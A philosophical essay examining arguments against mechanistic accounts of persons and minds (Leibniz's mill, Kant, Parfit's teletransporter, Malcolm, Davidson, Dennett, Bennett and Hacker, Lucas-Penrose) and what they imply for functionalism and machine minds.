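Borden Parker Bowne, an American philosopher of the generation before Stern, went further and held that only persons are fully real, and that the natural world is the continuing activity of God, who is also a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Bowne among the personalists who begin from each person's direct awareness of themselves. Bowne argued that mechanical explanations are products of a mind, so they cannot explain minds away. But a physiologist can explain digestion correctly even though she needs a working stomach to stay alive and do so.

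In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It argues that people call a machine intelligent because of the tasks it performs, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and relationships with others. It adds that treating the two as equivalent encourages people to judge one another by the work they can do, even though human worth does not depend on skill or success.

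The warning about human worth is sound, and many functionalists would agree with it. A functionalist can also require the right internal states rather than judge a mind by its output, and so can say that two systems perform the same task but only one understands it. The note's criticism therefore applies mainly to the coarsest descriptions, which consider only output.

### The argument these authors share

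None of these authors states the argument in exactly this form, but each supports some part of it:

1. A person is a unity, has purposes of their own, and cannot be replaced by anyone else.
2. A collection of parts has none of these features.
3. An account of something by its parts describes it only as a collection of parts.
4. So no account by parts captures a person.

The word "collection" makes the argument look stronger than it is. A heap of bars, rods and catches has no unity or purpose, but the same parts assembled in the right way make a drinks machine. Any good mechanistic explanation includes the arrangement of the parts, so the argument's third step is false of it. The argument's defenders would have to show that even a highly organised system lacks unity, purpose or irreplaceability.

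Some recent personalists defend a milder conclusion. Franck (2021), in *The Person at the Core of Psychological Science*, accepts that psychologists should study mechanisms, but thinks mechanisms are only a fraction of the subject. A neuroscientist needs some understanding of mental life to interpret a brain scan, and we can understand a person's action only if we know their values, expectations and history. Someone who knows how a piano works may still not know why the pianist chose a sad piece. A functionalist can accept all of this.

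### Whether Leibniz looked at the wrong scale

Crane reports an obvious reply to the mill, which John Searle illustrated with water. If we were small enough to walk around inside a water molecule, we would find nothing wet, yet molecules explain why water is wet. Similarly, a visitor walking around inside an enlarged copy of the lever version of the drinks machine would find a lowered bar and a rod, but nothing that looked like having been paid. To recognise the paid state, the visitor would have to work out what the bar does when someone inserts a coin or presses the button.

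Leibniz anticipated part of this reply. In the letter of 1702 he says that even eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would not help, because a finer machine differs from a mill only in degree. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks perception is hidden in parts too small to see, but not to Toland, who thought it lay in the organisation, which is hard to see when standing among the wheels.

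Leibniz also argued that matter does not naturally think, because we cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could produce thought. Duncan points out that he used the same reasoning against Isaac Newton. Nobody could conceive a mechanical explanation of how bodies attract one another across empty space, so Leibniz concluded that matter has no such natural power. He was wrong about gravity because he allowed only explanations in which one body pushes another. Duncan reasonably adds that allowing other kinds of physical explanation may not make thought any easier to explain. Still, the example shows that our sense of what is inexplicable can be unreliable.

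Leibniz sometimes held that failing to conceive something proves it impossible only if one can show where it conflicts with reason, as in another text of 1702 quoted in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* (Lodge, 2014). Lodge concludes that the mill only illustrates the argument and adds no premise to it.

Pruss (2010), in *Could Something Made of Gears Be a Person?*, rebuilds the mill as an argument against functionalism:

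1. If materialism is true, functionalism is true.
2. If functionalism is true, any physical system capable of sufficiently complex computation can be a mind.
3. A system of large gears, with a source of energy, can do computations of any complexity.
4. So if materialism is true, a mind could be made of gears.
5. But no mind could be made of gears, so materialism is false.

A biological naturalist would reject the first premise, because a materialist can think that gears are the wrong material. A functionalist who thinks that some of the relevant organisation is not computational would reject the second. A computational functionalist has to accept that gears could have a mind, and can reply as Chalmers did about Block's nation.

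However, Leibniz's mill argument does not support biological naturalism. Inside an enlarged brain we would find charged particles crossing membranes and molecules fitting into receptors, but we would not find perception there either. If failing to find perception among the gears is evidence that a machine cannot perceive, the same reasoning applies to neurons, as Leibniz intended.

One difficulty remains even at the right scale. Anyone who knows every row of the drinks machine's table can see why a lowered bar counts as the paid state, but someone who knew the complete organisation of a brain might still wonder why its activity feels like anything. This is why Leibniz's mill still seems persuasive, although he was writing about perception more broadly. The mill reveals a gap in our explanations that exists for every physical account of experience, whatever the material.

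### Unity and the words of a verse

The case for a simple soul depends mainly on unity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* illustrates this with a mirror. When someone stands in front of a mirror, its top represents their head and its bottom represents their feet, but no part represents the whole body. Another person looking at them sees one body. Leibniz thought that anything with parts can represent only as the mirror does, with the representation spread over its parts.

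Kant called this kind of argument the "Achilles" of reasoning about the soul because it seems to withstand the closest scrutiny. If several people each think of one word of a verse, none of them thinks the whole verse. The argument holds that if a thinking being had parts, each part would likewise have only part of the thought, so whatever thinks must be simple, meaning that it has no parts.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant replies that the unity of a thought may be collective. A body's motion is the combined motion of its parts, and our concepts don't rule out that a thought could also come from many things acting together. Kant also denies that the word "I" reveals a simple soul. The word seems to stand for something without parts only because it doesn't describe the thinker.

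The people in the example also only think their separate words. If they talked to one another, they could recite the verse in order, correct mistakes and notice a missing rhyme. They would then be using the verse as a whole, but whether the group had a thought of its own would still be a separate question, as it was with Block's nation.

Living bodies show that organisation can provide at least one kind of unity. The heart supplies the lungs with blood, the lungs supply the heart with oxygen, and neither lasts long without the other. Removing an animal's liver soon kills the rest of the animal, whereas a heap of sand can lose a grain without any change to the others.

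The unity of experience is harder to explain. Lodge discusses an example from the philosopher Margaret Wilson, who points out that seeing green while smelling cabbage is one experience, even if different parts of the brain process colour and smell. Integrated information theory is meant to explain this unity, but the evidence does not show that it succeeds.

A simple soul explains perception no better. Its simplicity guarantees that it is one thing, but Leibniz still has to explain how something without parts can contain the variety of even one ordinary thought. He answers that the soul represents the variety. Crane finds a jump in this argument, because Leibniz does not explain why the variety must be represented in the soul and not actually present in it.

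### Purposes of one's own

According to *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, Leibniz thought that mills cannot think because perception is active and matter is passive, so unity may not have been his main reason. On this reading, he is closer to Stern, who defined a person partly by goal-directed activity.

Control theory, the mathematical study of systems that regulate themselves, shows how passive parts can produce such activity. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that behaviour is purposeful when feedback about a goal guides it. A ship's automatic pilot is a simple case. It measures the ship's heading and turns the rudder according to a rule such as

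*rudder angle = k × (chosen heading − actual heading),*

where *k* determines how strongly it responds. If the wind pushes the ship ten degrees off course, the rudder moves to bring it back, and the correction shrinks as the error does. No part of the device wants to go north, but the whole keeps the ship heading north despite disturbances that nobody predicted.

Stern could say that this purpose belongs to the captain, who chose the heading. Living things are different because they set many of their own targets. During an infection, the brain may raise the body's target temperature from about 37 degrees to 39. A patient at 38 degrees then shivers and feels cold, despite being warmer than usual. No one outside the patient chose the new target, and reaching it can help the patient survive.

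Stern's later work makes it plausible that he meant this kind of regulation by purpose. In a 1928 essay, he explains that a person need not affirm a goal consciously, because the affirmation can lie in how they live and function. Such regulation still falls short of choosing a career or keeping a promise. But it shows that a system of parts can have purposes that its maker or user did not give it, so the second premise is false of purpose in general.

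Feedback does not meet Kant's requirement, because each movement of the rudder and each shiver follows from earlier events. But the same would be true of a soul that followed laws of its own, which is why Kant put freedom outside time. His requirement therefore counts against every natural account of a person, whether or not a person is taken to have parts.

### Whether a copy would do

Irreplaceability is the most serious problem for the view that only organisation matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant distinguished between price and dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged without loss for something of equal value, as one banknote can for another, whereas something with dignity has no equivalent. If a person were only a pattern of organisation, it seems that we could destroy someone without loss, provided that we had made a perfect copy.

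The English philosopher Bernard Williams examined duplication in the 1950s. He imagined that a man called Charles wakes up with the character of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and seems to remember his life. Everything Charles says that historians can check is correct. It is tempting to conclude that Charles is now Fawkes. But the same thing could happen to his brother Robert at the same time, and then:

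- if Charles is Fawkes and Robert is Fawkes, Charles is Robert;
- Charles is not Robert, because they are two men in two places;
- so they cannot both be Fawkes.

Neither brother has a better claim to be Fawkes than the other, so Williams concluded that neither is. He thought that even when only Charles changes, Charles becomes very like Fawkes without being him, since what happens to Robert has no bearing on who Charles is.

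Derek Parfit's teletransporter, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes the problem more personal. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all a traveller's cells while destroying their body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers entering the scanner and feels that the journey went well. In a later version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages their heart, and they will die within days. They can talk to the replica on Mars, who will live with the traveller's family and finish the traveller's work.

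The traveller and the replica are two people, since one can die while the other lives. Parfit accepted this but denied that it matters much. In his view, what we have reason to care about is the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, whatever causes it. He therefore thought that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, though few people in the traveller's position would find that comforting.

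Functionalists do not have to agree with Parfit, because neither functionalism nor organisational invariance implies that two systems with the same organisation are one individual. Similarly, the two numerals "1" in the string "1 1 2" are of the same type, but erasing one does not erase the other.

Two drinks machines can likewise have exactly the same organisation. Suppose someone puts a coin into one, and an engineer then builds a perfect copy of it. Both machines are now in the paid state, although only one has received a coin. Pressing the button on the copy produces a can and leaves the original as it was. In the same way, the replica on Mars seems to remember a wedding that only the traveller attended, and their lives will differ from now on.

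If organisation is what gives someone a mind, the replica matters as much as the traveller. But two strangers also matter equally, and nobody infers that it is acceptable for one to die because the other is still alive. Kant's distinction allows for this, since people can have equal dignity without being exchangeable. The traveller's death would end a life that the replica is not living. The traveller's family might also love the particular person with whom they share a past, not just anyone with the same qualities.

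If, as this reply holds, organisation does not settle which individual someone is, functionalists need to say what does. It might be the continuous existence of a brain, or an unbroken chain of mental states that does not branch. On the brain view, the traveller dies in the scanner even if no one else survives with their memories. But a brain can continue to exist while new molecules replace old ones, so even this view does not require a person to keep the same matter, nor does it show that only one kind of matter would do.

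Having no parts would not make a person irreplaceable either. Electrons have no known parts, yet they are interchangeable. Leibniz avoided this difficulty only by adding a separate principle, that no two things in nature are perfectly alike. Copying a person atom for atom in living tissue would raise the same questions as copying them in silicon.

### What Stern leaves open

Stern rejected mechanism, but his definition of a person begins with a being that has many parts. He called such a being a *unitas multiplex*, a unity of many. In his 1928 essay he also treated the concept of structure as neutral between mind and body, so it could describe someone's physical constitution as well as their mental life. He disagreed with mechanists about whether the unity and purposes of the whole are real causes or only the sum of what the parts do.

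Stern's view therefore gives no particular reason to think that minds need living tissue. A silicon system that formed a real unity with its own worth and pursued its own goals would satisfy his 1906 definition. Stern might well have denied that any machine could do this, but to be consistent he would have had to argue that it lacked one of these features of a person, rather than object to the silicon. *Antiqua et Nova* leaves less room for a silicon person, because it treats the human body as belonging to the person. That further claim needs its own defence, which neither Leibniz's mill nor Stern's mosaic provides.

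## The objection that reasons and mechanisms compete

Stern thought that explaining people by mechanisms turns them into things. A different objection does not depend on any special view of what a person is. If nerves and muscles fully explain why someone's limbs moved, the person's reasons seem to have nothing left to explain.

Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. We would normally say that he climbed because he wanted his hat. But a physiologist with a complete theory of the body could explain every movement of his limbs without mentioning the hat. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, uses this example to argue that the two explanations cannot both be true of the same climb.

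Malcolm defines "mechanism" as the doctrine that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those caused by outside forces. The body would be "as complete a causal system as is a gasoline engine". No such theory exists, and he asks whether anyone could coherently claim that one is true.

### Two explanations of one climb

Malcolm sets out both kinds of explanation as short arguments. In the case of the hat, they come to this:

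| | By his aim | By his nerves and muscles |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | Anyone who wants his hat and believes he must climb a ladder to get it will climb, unless something interferes | Any organism of structure S in neural state q will make movements m, unless something interferes |
| This case | The man wanted his hat and believed he must climb, and nothing interfered | The man had structure S and was in state q, and nothing interfered |
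| Conclusion | He climbed the ladder | His limbs made movements m |

The general premises differ in kind. The neural one is an ordinary law of nature, which experiments could refute. The one about aims is true because of what "want" means. If the man knew that a ladder was available, had no fear of heights, did not expect anyone to take the ladder away, and still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he was not really trying to get his hat back. So neuroscience could never show that the premise about aims is false. The most it could show is that the premise applies to nobody, and Malcolm argues that a complete neural theory would have exactly this result:

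1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements.
2. He would therefore have moved in the same way even if he had not intended to fetch his hat.
3. So his intention did not cause his movements, and the same is true of everyone's intentions.
4. Intentions are, by definition, states that lead to action when nothing interferes. States that never affected what anyone did would not be intentions.
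5. So if mechanism is true, nobody has intentions, and nobody does anything on purpose.

Malcolm argues that if mechanism is true, nobody does anything on purpose or for a reason. People make assertions on purpose, so nobody could assert that mechanism is true, and anyone who seems to assert it is a counterexample. Nobody could have grounds for believing it either, because speaking on the basis of grounds is also something people do for a reason.

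The sentence "I am unconscious" is similar, because sincerely asserting it shows that it is false. But other people can truly say that I am unconscious, whereas according to Malcolm's argument nobody can consistently assert mechanism.

He admits that this does not make mechanism false. Mechanism does not contradict itself, and the world might have contained only creatures for which it was true. The charge of self-refutation also depends entirely on the five steps before it. If a complete neural explanation leaves room for intentions, a mechanist can assert mechanism on purpose and for good reasons.

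### Whether he would have climbed anyway

Malcolm's argument depends heavily on the claim that the man would have moved in the same way without his intention. He supports it with a series of examples about a door. Someone turns the knob and the door opens, but a hidden electric motor opened it and turning the knob had no effect, so the person did not open the door. If another motor turned the knob, the person did not do that either. Malcolm then supposes that a complete neural theory explains the movement of the hand as well.

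But the motors work independently of the person. The door would have opened even if nobody had touched the knob, and that is why turning the knob did not open it. The example doesn't show that a person's neural states are independent of their intentions in this way.

Alvin Goldman made the central reply in 1969. He concedes that, leaving aside cases with two separate causes, an intention can cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it. But he denies that a sufficient neural cause makes the intention unnecessary. Suppose the man is in neural state *q* only when he intends to fetch his hat. Without the intention, he would not have been in state *q* and would have stayed on the ground. To conclude that he would have climbed anyway, we have to imagine removing the intention but keeping the neural state, which may be impossible.

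The two explanations then no longer compete. In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, Kim (1990) defends the principle that no event has more than one complete and *independent* explanation, but even he accepts that the same behaviour can be explained both by reasons and by mechanisms.

Malcolm expected mechanists to try to tie intentions to neural states, and he objected to three ways of doing it. Identity theorists would have to either find out whether an intention is located in the brain, a question he considered meaningless, or explain how having an intention could be the same property as being in a neural state. Epiphenomenalists, who think the neural state causes both the intention and the movement, would have to allow for a world in which people always did exactly what they intended not to do. Behaviourists, who define an intention by the behaviour that expresses it, could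 never finish their definition. A man may intend to climb and then stop because he is afraid of looking ridiculous, so the definition would also have to mention fears and beliefs.

The objection to epiphenomenalism is a good one, but functionalists can answer it. They define intentions, fears and beliefs by their causal roles, so a state that always kept people off ladders could not be the intention to climb one. Because they define these states together, they need not define any of them by behaviour alone.

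The drinks machine shows that a definitional truth and a mechanical explanation can both hold. By definition, a machine in the paid state gives a drink when someone presses the button, unless something is broken, so no discovery about circuits could refute this. An engineer can still explain why this machine dropped a can by pointing to the high voltage in its memory circuit, and nobody would infer that the paid state made no difference.

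The comparison also preserves Malcolm's correct point that physiology does not explain why people tend to do what they intend, just as electronics does not explain why machines in the paid state give drinks. Physiology may explain how a body can have intentions at all.

### The reason he acted on

Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 paper that reasons are causes. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for changing the prevailing view.

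Suppose the man on the ladder had two equally good reasons to climb. He wanted his hat, and he also wanted to look at the gutters. He might still have climbed only for the hat. Both reasons make the climb sensible, so that can't be what makes one of them the reason he acted on. Davidson answers that he acted on the reason that caused him to climb, and it is hard to see what else could make the difference.

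Many opponents replied that causes and effects must be separate things that only experience can connect, whereas wanting and acting are connected by meaning. Davidson answered that whether a cause and its effect are connected by meaning depends on how we describe them. If a spark caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the spark still caused it. In the same way, the man's wanting his hat may be an event in his brain. It is connected by meaning to climbing when we describe it as a desire, and it falls under a law of nature when we describe it physiologically.

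This also avoids one of Malcolm's objections to the identity theory. Davidson needs to claim only that this particular desire is this particular brain event. He does not claim that the property of wanting a hat is identical with any neural property, and he thinks no strict laws connect the two.

Davidson therefore concedes a good deal to Malcolm's side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he holds that there are no strict deterministic laws for predicting and explaining mental events. We attribute beliefs and desires to people by asking what would make their conduct reasonable, a standard that physics does not use. So even a finished neuroscience could not simply replace explanations that cite reasons.

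Davidson's account also has a problem, which he illustrates with a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber realises that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way, and Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, points out that it is difficult to say what the right way is. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. Davidson's causal account is incomplete, but it still explains more than an account that cannot distinguish the hat from the gutters.

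Malcolm allows that we may call the man's wish for his hat a cause of his climbing, in the broad sense that the wish helps to explain why he climbs. But he thinks that a complete neural cause would exclude the wish. Davidson answers that the wish may be part of that neural cause.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Daniel Dennett's "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), which Watson (1982) reprints next to Malcolm's paper in the collection *Free Will*, tries to explain why mechanisms seem to drive out reasons. Dennett distinguishes three *stances*, or ways of predicting what something will do. His example is a chess computer:

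- From the *physical stance*, one works out the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious.
- From the *design stance*, one works it out from the program, assuming that nothing is broken.
- From the *intentional stance*, one asks what move would be reasonable, given the information the computer has.

Someone who predicts from the physical stance assumes neither that the system is rational nor that it is irrational. To predict whether a pocket calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, we normally do the multiplication ourselves and expect the calculator to agree. If its designer knew no mathematics, we check the blueprints, and if someone has just dropped it, we may have to look at the parts. The physical explanation of why it had to display 108 gives us no reason to doubt that 108 is the right answer.

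Dennett thinks that simple cases have misled philosophers. He imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects an unconscious hatred, and someone else suspects a bet. Then a surgeon finds a tiny injury in the speech area of the man's brain, and both explanations fail, because the injury would have stopped him from saying the word whatever he wanted or believed. But if we had twenty volumes describing how a man's whole nervous system controls his behaviour, we could not conclude that his reasons don't explain what he does, because the description would include the ways in which he responds to evidence and argument.

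Arguments have physical effects too, since they set the air vibrating and change what happens in a listener's brain. The important distinction for Dennett is between affecting a person through information and short-circuiting their reasoning. If I creep up behind you and shout "Flinch, please!", you will flinch because the shout startled you, not because I asked you to.

This distinction helps with Malcolm's most disturbing example. A boy runs after a ball, and a technician can predict every movement of his legs from the state of his nervous system, without regard to where the ball is. In another version, the technician controls the boy's movements directly, and we cannot see any difference. Malcolm thinks that if this happened often enough, we would stop believing that other people act on their desires.

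When the ball bounces off a wall, a boy who is chasing it will turn, but a boy controlled by the technician will keep running in the same direction unless the technician intervenes again. A single run may look the same in both cases, but the difference also depends on what would have happened otherwise, as with the drinks machine. If the technician only predicts the boy's movements from his nervous system, the prediction already depends on where the ball is, because light from the ball changes that system as it reaches the boy's eyes.

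Dennett concedes that a mechanism with a finite design cannot respond sensibly to every possible situation. His example is the *Sphex* wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow and goes inside to inspect before pulling the cricket in. When an experimenter moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the edge and inspected the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. People are far more flexible, but if they are mechanisms, there must be situations they could not respond to sensibly either. This concession is minor, because people are obviously not perfectly rational.

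A bigger weakness is that Dennett judges the intentional stance by whether it works. He says that we can adopt it towards a chess computer whether or not the computer really has beliefs. Malcolm could answer that talk of the man's wish for his hat may be useful even if the wish had no effect. Dennett deliberately leaves aside whether a desire could be identical with a physical state, so a reply to Malcolm also needs an argument from Goldman or Davidson.

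With that help, the case against Malcolm is strong. His best remaining answer is that nobody has made the identity of intentions and neural states intelligible, but that is much weaker than showing that the two kinds of explanation compete. Malcolm himself writes in a postscript that he has not really proved that they exclude each other, and that he hopes to provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility. He adds that speech stops sounding like speech when we imagine a technician producing it, and wonders whether a misleading picture is responsible. Dennett's distinction suggests that it is, because a technician who produces someone's words bypasses that person's reasons, while an ordinary working brain does not.

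### What the brain does and what a person does

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raise a different objection to mechanistic accounts. They accuse neuroscientists of crediting the brain with things that only a whole human being or animal can do, such as believing, deciding and interpreting. Francis Crick, for example, wrote that what we see is what our brain believes to be there. Bennett and Hacker call this the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, a brain does not believe anything, just as the lowered bar in the lever machine does not sell drinks.

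They consider such statements meaningless rather than false. We learn to use the word "believe" by applying it to creatures that speak and act, and a brain does neither. They do not deny that people need brains to think, or that neuroscientists can discover what has to happen in the brain when someone thinks.

Dennett replied that he had himself warned in 1969 against confusing people with their parts. But he defended describing parts of the brain as if they had very simple, limited versions of beliefs and aims. Engineers describe parts of a computer this way, and he argued that we can find out whether it helps in neuroscience by trying it. He saw no harm in it as long as each part does less than the whole, and its own parts do less still, until they are so simple that nobody is tempted to describe them as believing anything.

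John Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. We may need to see someone wince before we can say they are in pain, but the pain is not the wincing. Searle thinks conscious processes go on in the brain, and he is right that the way we learn a word need not determine where the thing it names takes place. But a process can go on in the brain without the brain being the one who feels the pain, so his objection does not refute Bennett and Hacker's whole position.

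The fault lies only in the wording if the explanation still works when reworded. Seth's theory of perception describes the brain as guessing what causes the signals from the senses. We can restate this without "guessing" by describing how some cells produce signals that cancel the expected input and how other cells respond to the difference. Nothing in the explanation is lost, so the original wording was at worst careless. But suppose someone explains vision by saying that the brain forms a picture and then looks at it. Here the charge identifies a real failure, because the explanation is incomplete without the looking, and with it we need another explanation of how the brain sees the picture.

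A scientist can explain what a whole does by what its parts do without crediting any part with doing what the whole does. The better explanations avoid that mistake, so it is not a failure of mechanistic explanation in general.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Malcolm argues that if people were mechanisms, they could not do things for reasons. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human reasoning goes beyond what any machine could do, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument relies on a theorem about *formal systems*, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A system is *consistent* if nobody could derive both a sentence and its denial in it. A computer can apply the rules, and Lucas assumes that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system.

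1. Take any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G.
3. If F did contain a proof of G, one could also derive in F that such a proof exists, which amounts to the denial of G. F would then be inconsistent. So F contains no proof of G.
4. G is therefore true, and we can see that it is true.
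5. A machine that corresponds to F cannot prove G. So we can do something that this machine cannot, and we are not that machine.
6. The same reasoning applies to every such machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

Gödel's theorem covers the first three steps, and nobody disputes them. The fourth is mistaken because we need to know that F is consistent before we can see that G is true. Putnam pointed this out in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. We can prove the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G is true", but that statement is also provable in F, so it gives us no advantage over the machine so far.

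We may have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove would be far too complicated for anyone to tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. Even experts misjudge much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume of this work was about to appear, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system was inconsistent.

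Lucas replied that if we were inconsistent machines, we would be willing to assert anything, because in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. People do not do that, and they try to correct contradictions when they find them. But an engineer could build a machine that behaves the same way. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still produce a false result that it later withdraws, so working correctly does not guarantee that all its outputs are consistent with one another.

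Penrose argues more carefully that mathematicians could not be using a procedure that they *know* to be sound, or to lead only to truths. If they knew a procedure was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, although the procedure could not prove it. This is right, but mathematicians might be using a sound procedure without being able to identify it or know that it is sound. Paul Benacerraf drew a similar conclusion from Lucas's argument in 1967, suggesting that we may be machines but cannot find out which ones.

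People can have blind spots of this kind too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave, in effect, the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and nobody concludes from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that he lacks.

### What these arguments would mean for functionalism

If Malcolm were right that a complete physical cause excludes reasons, that would be a problem for biological naturalists as well as functionalists, because neurons obey the laws of nature as much as chips do. *Malcolm's Argument*, a philosophy teacher's reconstruction, applies the reasoning to machines and infers that they cannot act autonomously, because everything they do has a mechanical explanation. But if the same is true of human beings, as mechanism implies, then people cannot act autonomously either.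 The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer living tissue to silicon.

Bennett and Hacker's charge does not count against functionalism about whole persons or animals. They take from Wittgenstein the idea that we can apply words such as "sees" and "believes" only to human beings and to what behaves like them. A silicon robot might behave enough like a human being for these words to apply to it. But their view conflicts with the claim that a program, or a brain kept alive in a jar, could be a thinker by itself. Some functionalists make that claim, while others include a body's concrete inputs and outputs in the organisation that matters.

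The argument from Gödel's theorem is the only one here that would refute computational functionalism in particular. If it worked, no program could match human mathematical understanding, and a mind would need something that no computation supplies. Even then, the missing element could be part of the mind's organisation, which need not be computational. Penrose looks for it in quantum processes, possibly in microtubules, and such a theory does not by itself restrict minds to living cells.
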